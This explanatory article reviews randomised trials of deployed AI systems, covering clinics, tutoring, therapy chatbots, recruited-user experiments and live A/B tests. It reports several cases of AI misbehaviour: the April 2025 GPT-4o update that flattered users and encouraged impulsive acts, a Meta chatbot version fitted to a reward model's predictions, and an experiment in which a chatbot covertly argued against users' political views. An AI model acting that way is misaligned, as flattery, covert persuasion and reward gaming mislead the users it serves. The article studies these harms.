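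| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The AI arm does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients went to the clinic where failures are common. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis largely avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic and then combining the comparisons. Adjusting for officers can also matter, because one officer with many patients and many failures strongly affects the raw totals.

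In Kenya, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, which fits this explanation. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the estimates agree more than 16 separate results would. The adjusted figure is still the better guide. Assigning officers separately within each clinic would have kept the mix of patients similar between the groups, so readers would have had to rely less on the model.

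Neither figure shows a clear difference. The researchers had planned for a large effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They estimate the true effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. That range is fairly reassuring about common problems. However, the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI arm and only 29 in the control arm. With about 100 failures in each arm, this imbalance could affect the result if people who got worse were harder to reach.

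### Whether the Kenyan tool was safe

Agweyu and colleagues state in their summary that AI assistance "was safe". Later in the paper they warn, based on different evidence, that the lack of a difference in rare severe events "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence".

The first relies mainly on case reviews. The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and independent reviewers linked none of them to AI Consult. Case review works well when harm has a visible cause, such as a wrong dose that the AI suggested, but much less well for omissions. If a green signal reassured an officer who would otherwise have ordered a test, the record may show only that the patient got worse.

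Comparing the arms can reveal that kind of harm without anyone tracing its cause, but it takes many more patients. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI arm and 17 in the control arm died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might have cut the odds of a serious event by 70% or nearly doubled them. Simulations by two outside academics suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The sample-size formula gives a similar total, 110,000, for detecting a rise from 0.3% to 0.4%. The trial's organisers decided not to extend it.

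The trial also had no non-inferiority margin for safety, which is a limit set in advance on how much extra harm is acceptable. "Safe" in the summary is best read as "no harm that reviewers could trace to the tool", though someone who reads only the summary could easily take it to mean more.

The trial also included a small output audit. Panel physicians read 1,000 pieces of advice that had appeared with a red signal:

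| Panel's rating of the advice | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The last two rows add up to 4.2% (95% interval about 3.0% to 5.4%), or roughly one in 24 pieces of advice in cases the system had marked as critical. This is not a failure rate for the whole tool, because the review did not cover green signals, where the most worrying error would be a dangerous plan that the AI let through.

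Officers followed the red-alert advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe, so most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to follow good advice fully. This may help explain why patients' results changed so little. It also casts some doubt on the idea that clinicians will reliably filter out an AI system's mistakes, since they set aside so much good advice.

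### Trials in which staff read the AI's messages

AI Consult's advice reached patients only through a professional. Tutoring and therapy chatbots write to their users directly, so researchers in two trials had staff read the messages, before they were sent in one trial and afterwards in the other.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. Over seven weeks in May and June 2025, pupils who got the first question on a topic wrong received help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to read a pre-written hint and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each tutoring session, the software randomly assigned the pupil either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM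 supervised by a human tutor. The pupils' screens looked the same either way.

Supervising tutors reviewed each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it and could approve, edit or replace it. They approved 74.4% of 3,617 drafts unchanged and altered the other 926. Most changes were small, with a median of 59 characters. The most common reason for an edit was pace (44.3% of edits), because LearnLM tended to keep asking probing questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, for example by making a message more personal.

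After the trial, the tutors reviewed the edits and found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. That count probably misses some errors, because it came only from messages that a tutor had changed and would not include mistakes in drafts approved without edits. Even if all 3,617 drafts were free of harmful content, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about one harmful draft in 1,200.

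| | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Eventually answered a question on the topic correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM sessions were better, which is encouraging but not conclusive. LearnLM's advantage over hints is much more certain.

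The other trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and his colleagues compared people who used it with people on a waiting list, as Psychiatric News reported in *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Staff again checked every message, but only after Therabot had sent it. They contacted participants to correct inappropriate replies, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

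The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. Only the corrections count as chatbot errors, since the safety interventions reflect how unwell some participants were. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each over four weeks, so both kinds of intervention were rare per message. Symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell significantly more among chatbot users than among people on the waiting list.

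Checking replies afterwards leaves time for a bad one to do harm. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes increased use at times associated with being unwell, such as the middle of the night, when a correction might well take longer. The waiting list is also a weak comparison for safety, because staff could notice suicidal messages only from people who had the chatbot. The 15 interventions therefore have no equivalent in the other arm.

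Neither trial shows how the chatbot would perform alone. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that a trial's results apply only to the combination of model, professionals and working routine that it tested. Tutors in the LearnLM trial changed 926 of the model's drafts. A school that bought LearnLM without the tutors would be using a different treatment, because pupils would receive such drafts unedited.

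### Updates, leaks between arms and narrow outcomes

The model behind a chatbot may change during a trial, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists among the main threats to such trials. If the model is updated halfway through, early and late participants receive different treatments, and the result is an average of the two. The guidelines therefore advise researchers to pin (fix) the model version for the whole trial.

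Even a careful report can leave it unclear which version of a model was used. Agweyu and colleagues identify their model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they enrolled their first patients on 22 April. Either the date is a mistake or the officers used an earlier version at the start.

Most reports in Ko and colleagues' review told readers less than that. The review checked 74 reports, two of them about the same trial, against CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for reporting trials of AI systems:

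| Information | Reports that gave it in full |
|---|---|
| Version of the AI system | 17 of 74 (23.0%) |
| Standing instructions to the model (not on the checklist) | 20 of 74 (27.0%) |
| The AI's errors, or why nobody analysed them | 27 of 74 (36.5%) |
| How researchers handled poor-quality input | 0 of 72 |

The scoring was strict, since a report earned full marks for the version only if it also covered details such as whether the version had changed during the trial. Many reports gave part of the information. Ko and colleagues also think the checklist suits chatbots badly on the last point. Its drafters had in mind data such as medical scans, whose quality researchers can measure, whereas a chatbot's user makes up the input on the spot. This seems a fair defence of the researchers, but the missing information still matters because the wording of a question is one of the main reasons answers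 vary. A hospital that knows neither the version nor the instructions cannot tell whether the system it wants to buy is the one that did well in the trial.

Participants in the control group can also weaken a trial by using AI anyway, and the guidelines recommend activity logs or screen recordings to detect this. The main analysis should still count everyone in their assigned arm, because people who break the rules may differ from those who follow them. In Kenya, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. The error caused 45 protocol violations, 0.4% of the consultations recruited, which is too few to shrink the measured effect much.

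Logs cannot record every way in which one arm of a trial influences the other. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that officers in the same clinic may have discussed cases with each other. In the LearnLM trial, the same tutors worked in both kinds of session, and three of the five interviewed said they had learned something about teaching from supervising the AI. If they used what they learned when working alone, the human sessions improved and LearnLM's measured lead shrank.

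The guidelines also warn against narrow outcomes, which capture only the part of a task that AI makes easier. The clearest benefit in the Kenyan trial may be an example. Physicians graded the notes from a sample of 2,000 consultations and rated those of officers with AI Consult as better. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high as for officers without it, and the results for treatment plans and completeness were similar. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the physicians were partly grading the AI's writing. Measures closer to what officers did for patients, such as correct use of antibiotics and new diagnoses of high blood pressure, showed no clear change.

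Schools face the same problem when a pupil's work improves only while the AI is helping. Mukundan and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bastani and others with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students given a general GPT-4 chatbot scored higher during practice, but when the researchers took it away, they did worse than students who had never had it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this loss. If the researchers had measured only practice scores, both versions would have looked like a clear success.

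Under the guidelines, researchers should name possible harms in advance, including loss of skill and over-reliance, and look for them in the same way in both arms. Some harms may appear only after long use or after the tool is withdrawn. The Kenyan trial followed patients for 14 days and did not test whether officers who had used AI Consult for months diagnosed less well without it.

### Predictive policing

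People who live where police are testing forecasting software usually cannot choose whether to take part, unlike the pupils and tutors who agreed to join the LearnLM trial and the patients in Kenya who gave written consent. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports trials in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two of the police force in Kent, England. The trials tested a model of the kind that seismologists use to forecast aftershocks, which treats each crime as temporarily making others nearby more likely.

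In Los Angeles, the control patrols went to places that human crime analysts had picked. Patrols that followed the software's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4% per 1,000 minutes of patrol time, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations. The measure covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

The research organisation RAND, however, found no meaningful drop in property crime when it ran a randomised trial of a forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. The institute also notes that several of the researchers behind the 2015 study had a financial stake in PredPol, which sold such software.

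The larger problem is the choice of outcome. A count of burglaries does not include a resident whom officers stop without good reason because a forecast sent them to that street. That person never enrolled, cannot withdraw and may not know about the trial. Counting arrests would not solve this, since arrest records depend on where the police look as well as on who offends, as Mukundan and colleagues note. A fuller trial would also have measured complaints, searches that found nothing and residents' trust in the police in both arms.

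### Measuring harm, and the next version

Randomisation lets researchers attribute a difference between arms to the AI system, but it does not ensure that they measured the right thing. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that summarises medical records. A trial might show that it saves doctors time without measuring whether the summaries leave out something important. They cite an evaluation of 100 emergency-department visits in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information, although the average potential for harm was low. To find out whether such omissions hurt patients, researchers would need to define a serious omission, look for it in both arms and follow the patients into later care. These steps require medical knowledge, however large the sample.

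A result also does not automatically apply to the system's next version. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" for this reason, and expect newer models to do better. The LearnLM team had moved to a newer Gemini model by the time it published, which it recommended to anyone who wanted to repeat the trial. Mukundan and colleagues say that researchers who want to apply a finding to a new setting need to state what differs from the old one and which causal relationships stay the same.

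The harm from AI Consult's advice depends on how often the advice is unsafe and how often officers act on it. In the red-alert review, 42 of 1,000 pieces of advice were unsafe, and officers fully followed about one in five of the 1,000. If they followed unsafe advice as often as the rest, they fully followed about eight unsafe pieces. Suppose a new version halves the number of unsafe pieces to 21 but explains its advice so well that officers fully follow 60% of it. They would then fully follow about 13 unsafe pieces. The new version would do better in an audit of its advice but lead to more unsafe decisions. It might still help patients overall, because officers would also follow much more of the good advice, but the trial of the old version could not show whether it did.

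## Randomised experiments with recruited users

In most of the trials in clinics and schools, a professional used the AI system or staff read its messages. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no such help. To study what happens without it, researchers recruit volunteers, often through websites that pay research participants, and ask them to complete a set task or use the system for a set period.

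With recruited volunteers, researchers can test hazardous situations that no clinic or school could allow, such as an unsupervised chatbot advising on a possible brain haemorrhage. They can also keep the model version constant and record every message. These experiments are less realistic than studies of ordinary use, because a volunteer who is asked to imagine a headache is not in pain, and people who sign up for paid online studies may be more at ease with computers than other users.

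### Medical advice without a doctor

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

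Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through up to two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers collected 600 responses per arm and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

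| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of a little under half. The arms did not differ significantly on the course of action, but with 600 responses in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points.

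The table shows that, averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell from 95% when the model had the whole scenario to 69% in conversation. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so the larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

Omissions by participants explain much of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The chatbot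 suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

The later drop has more to do with how the chatbots presented their suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

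The models' replies were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They instructed copies of GPT-4o to act as patients without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to people's scores. Exam questions were also a poor guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing questions about a condition while its human users scored below 20% on the matching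 scenario. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, concludes in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

### Invented cases and retired models

Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, told the New York Times that people may ask about made-up cases differently from how they ask about their own health. This could bias the result in either direction. A sick person can answer follow-up questions that the written scenario does not cover, but fear may make it harder to describe symptoms clearly. Participants also received only £2.25 each, which may not have motivated much effort. The control group had the same scenarios and pay, so the comparison between arms is more reliable than each arm's percentages. Even so, low effort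 may hurt results more with a chatbot, because its advice depends on what the user types.

Bean and colleagues reply that invented cases limit the risk to participants, and that tests should become more realistic once models do well on scenarios. The small number of scenarios seems a more serious weakness. Hundreds of responses per arm allow precise estimates for these ten cases, but they cannot show how people would fare with a rare disease or unusual symptoms.

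The other objection is that the models are out of date. According to CNA, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had phased out the tested model and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether users will benefit or the gap between model and user performance will grow.

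The study's figures support some of that caution. The old models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could add little on that measure. Follow-up questions should help with missing information, but they would not by themselves help people choose among several suggestions. The scenarios are public, so someone could rerun the experiment on a current model, but a model trained after the scenarios were published may have seen the answers.

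### Acting on advice about one's own life

Bean's participants had nothing to gain or lose by following the advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked people about their own problems instead. Their study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults, chosen to be representative of the UK population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Participants in eight of the nine arms discussed their health, career or relationships, while those in the control arm discussed hobbies.

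The eight advice arms covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's standing instructions stressed safety or barely mentioned it, whether they asked for concrete actions or general advice, and whether the model had the participant's personal details. In this factorial design, each setting splits the whole group in half, so researchers can test all three on the same people.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice arms said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby arm, where the chatbot also made suggestions. Personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two settings made no clear difference. People were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences than trivial advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. All these figures are self-reported, and some participants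 may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

Because so many people acted on the advice, Luettgau and colleagues needed to know whether it was safe. Clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors wrote grading criteria and scored sample replies from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). The researchers used these scores to train a small AI grader. It separated safe replies from harmful ones with 96% accuracy in a test that left out the borderline replies at level 2. On the full scale, it picked the correct level 70% of the time.

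The grader checked every reply before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any that the grader flagged. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have received at least one. These figures exclude harmful replies that the grader missed, so the true rate could be higher. Instructions that stressed safety did not measurably reduce harmful replies, but with only 22 people affected, the trial could have detected only a large reduction.

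Luettgau and colleagues point out that their trial tested GPT-4o with the filter, an extra safeguard that ordinary users did not have, and that the low rate of harm does not show that AI advice is safe in general.

Taking the advice did not leave participants feeling better. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared (−0.02 on a combined score, interval −0.07 to 0.04). In every arm, roughly 6% to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety.

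Since participants in the control arm also talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether these conversations were better or worse than no conversation. People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better anyway.

### Loneliness after weeks of use

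A 20-minute conversation cannot reveal harm that builds up through habit. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine arms, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three types of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

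People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

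The comparisons between arms are better evidence of cause and effect. People in both voice arms ended up less dependent on the chatbot and slightly less lonely than people in the text arm. Compared with free conversation, personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence. However, the main analysis adjusted for daily use, which the assigned arm had affected: it averaged 6.16 minutes with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can reintroduce the bias that randomisation removes, so these small effects remain uncertain.

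The trial had no arm without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effects of giving up AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. About half, chosen at random, had to stop for 14 days and the rest for one day, while software blocked more than 30 AI services. The one-day break gave the control group a similar experience, so that participants would be less likely to guess the study's purpose and dropout would be less likely to differ between the groups.

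Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between people.) That group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

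This trial provides some of the best evidence that everyday AI use can slightly increase loneliness, but the effect is small enough that ordinary flaws could distort it. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations could have affected the ratings. According to iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final measurement, compared with 74.3% of the control group. If the people who dropped out of the control group were less lonely than those who stayed, that could produce part of the difference. The researchers also designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. When a trial that size detects a much smaller effect, chance has often inflated the estimate.

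### Covert and open persuasion

Political persuasion is another harm that could build up slowly. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describes an experiment, conducted with Velez and Nikolovski, that compared a hidden influence with an obvious one. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up
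- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The covert effect may be zero. If the arms were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people. Chance alone would then typically move the difference between two arms by about 0.04 standard deviations (somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier views). A true shift of two or three points is also possible, and could matter if a widely used chatbot caused it.

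The open conversation's effect fits earlier work. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found, across 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Such effects fade. *AI chatbots can influence voters* (Vanguard, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments with voters, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. At those rates, a shift of 21 points would shrink to about 7 to 10, still well above the covert result.

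Kalla concludes that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world, although a successful covert campaign would be hard to spot.

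The two arms differed in exposure as well as secrecy. Everyone in the open arm had a whole conversation about the policy, while someone in the covert arm might have mentioned it once in eight weeks or not at all. The result is therefore a good estimate of a covert chatbot's effect when people raise a single policy as often as they naturally would. It is much weaker evidence of how persuasive each covert argument is, or of the effect of a chatbot that steers conversations towards politics.

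### Harms that nobody thought to measure

All these experiments began with an already identified hazard, such as bad medical advice or loneliness, and the researchers chose outcomes to match. Several teams also preregistered their plans, which means they published them before collecting data so that they could not pick whichever result looked best afterwards. But outcomes chosen for one hazard can miss others. A loneliness questionnaire, for example, will not reveal that a chatbot gives out the wrong emergency number. Set tasks further limit which problems can appear, because a volunteer given a scenario about gallstones will not ask the chatbot about a will.

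Reading transcripts can reveal unexpected faults. Bean and colleagues noticed the wrong phone numbers because they read 30 of their 1,800 chatbot conversations. But a random sample of 30 has about a 21% chance of missing a fault that affects one conversation in 20 (0.95<sup>30</sup>), and a 97% chance of missing one that affects one in 1,000.

Open-ended questions can also suggest ideas. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Unplanned analysis of the data is another source of ideas, but searching through many possible patterns turns up some false ones by chance. In an exploratory search of this kind, Fang and colleagues found that people who heard a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier. It would take a new trial to find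 out whether the effect is real.

### The ethics of exposing volunteers to a suspected harm

Medical researchers usually justify random assignment by equipoise, which means that experts are unsure which arm of the trial will do better. This justification suits a trial of a medical chatbot that might help or hinder its users, but it is weak when researchers have altered a chatbot to manipulate people, because the participants have almost nothing to gain.

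The main argument for such experiments is that people already face these hazards with nobody measuring the results. Luettgau and colleagues cite estimates that up to a tenth of the world's population regularly uses language models and that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. A trial with 2,000 people adds very little to that exposure and could lead to better protection for everyone else. The objection is that a researcher who assigns someone to a suspected harm is responsible for what follows, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for advice at home has chosen to do so. This does not rule out such trials, but the risk to each volunteer has to be small, however useful the results.

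Keeping the risk to participants small also prevents researchers from learning much of what they most want to know. Luettgau and colleagues limited their trial to one short conversation, did not recruit people who were mentally ill, filtered out harmful replies and told everyone where to find mental health support. They write that deliberately varying how serious people's problems were would have been ethically very difficult. Yet the most alarming reports about chatbots concern people in distress who talk to them for long periods. Fang's participants averaged only about five minutes a day. A finding of no harm in such a trial is reassuring about brief use by people who are mostly well, but developers should not cite it as evidence about vulnerable users.

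Taking the chatbot away, as Zhao and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem because researchers can study existing heavy users without exposing anyone to more AI. Participants had to be using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, nearly three times the average in Fang's trial. A sudden break could still hurt someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support, so researchers would need to screen for such reliance.

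Covert persuasion raises a different problem, which is consent. In the earlier voter experiments, researchers told participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI, as Vanguard reports. Telling people that a chatbot will secretly argue with them would turn the covert arm into an open one. The usual compromise is to get consent for a study whose full purpose stays hidden, have an ethics committee approve the deception and explain everything at the end. (In experiments on live products, users may not know that they are in a study at all.)

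Explaining the experiment to volunteers afterwards may not undo a change of opinion, so the choice of topic matters. Slightly altering someone's view of one economic policy probably does little harm. Giving volunteers bad medical advice without their knowledge would not be acceptable, because someone might act on bad advice about chest pain before the researchers could explain.

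## A/B tests on live products

Companies that run chatbots try out new versions on their own customers through A/B tests. Software randomly gives some users the new version and others the current one, and the company compares how the two groups behave. Users bring their own questions, unlike the volunteers who read invented cases of gallstones, and everyone will get the new version if it does well. These are also the largest trials of deployed AI, because a popular product can enrol more people in a day than a clinical trial does in months.

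### What companies measure

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used A/B tests to develop chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave each arm 10% of the traffic and compared the arms over seven days. Both main outcomes measured engagement. "Breadth" was the average share of the test period during which people were active, and "depth" was the average amount of use among those who used the chatbot at all. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch beat the previous version, by up to 8.8% on breadth and 19.4% on depth.

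The eighth, V12, shows why live tests are worth running. Before its release, Meta used a reward model, an AI model trained to predict what people will prefer, to compare V12's replies to real users' messages with the old version's. The reward model rated V12's replies higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, because training had fitted V12 to the reward model's predictions rather than to what users preferred.

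Comparing average depth between the two arms can mislead. Randomisation makes the arms alike, but the people in each arm who decide to use the chatbot may differ. If a new version attracts many casual users who chat for a minute, average depth falls even though nobody chats less.

Meta checked safety separately from the two main outcomes, using automatic filters and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. These checks can catch an abusive message, but Meta still counted heavy use as success. In the four-week ChatGPT trial with volunteers, the heaviest users were also the loneliest.

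Live tests can also rank two models differently from a test on fixed questions, because people change what they ask. In an invented example from Li (2026), *When Both Sides Adapt*, 100 users of each model start with a routine writing request. Those who get an unusable reply leave, those who get a usable one make another routine request, and those who get an excellent one try something difficult.

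| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable replies to routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable replies to difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests, routine and difficult | 80 and 10 | 10 and 80 |
| Usable replies to second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good on both kinds of request, but it loses the A/B test because its users trust it with harder requests. A count of harmful replies could mislead in the same way. People may ask a model they trust about chest pain and use a weaker one only for recipes, so the better model could have the higher count. Li recommends reporting what users asked in each arm and the results for each kind of request.

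### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a growing share of its users and stops if something goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad version reaches, but it does not by itself provide a fair comparison. If the first users are volunteers, or all live in one country, they differ from everyone else. Comparing this week's figures with last week's mixes the effect of the new version with everything else that changed.

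Companies can avoid this by choosing users at random at each stage and following a control group over the same days. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports such a test of a conversational assistant at the 5% stage, with 2,674 users. Replies that sent users to a human agent at their request fell from 5.60% to 3.08% of all replies. To check whether people who needed a human still got one, the team also measured how often users actually reached a human. That rate hardly changed (8.56% and 8.20%), although a test this small could miss a fall of about one percentage point.

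### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

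Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees who said that users were also more likely to return to this version daily.

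Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to its good metrics. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, whereas three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

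The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Complaints followed at once. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this March version was one of those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic.

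The test did not measure the harm, which can happen in any trial. Here the harm also raised the scores that were measured, so the worse version scored better. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The test was an especially poor check because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it by the same kind of rating.

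People can prefer a worse product without realising it is worse. In Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, researchers describe their experiment with 179 volunteers. Advertising, whether hidden or labelled, made a chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, but many participants still preferred the replies that contained it.

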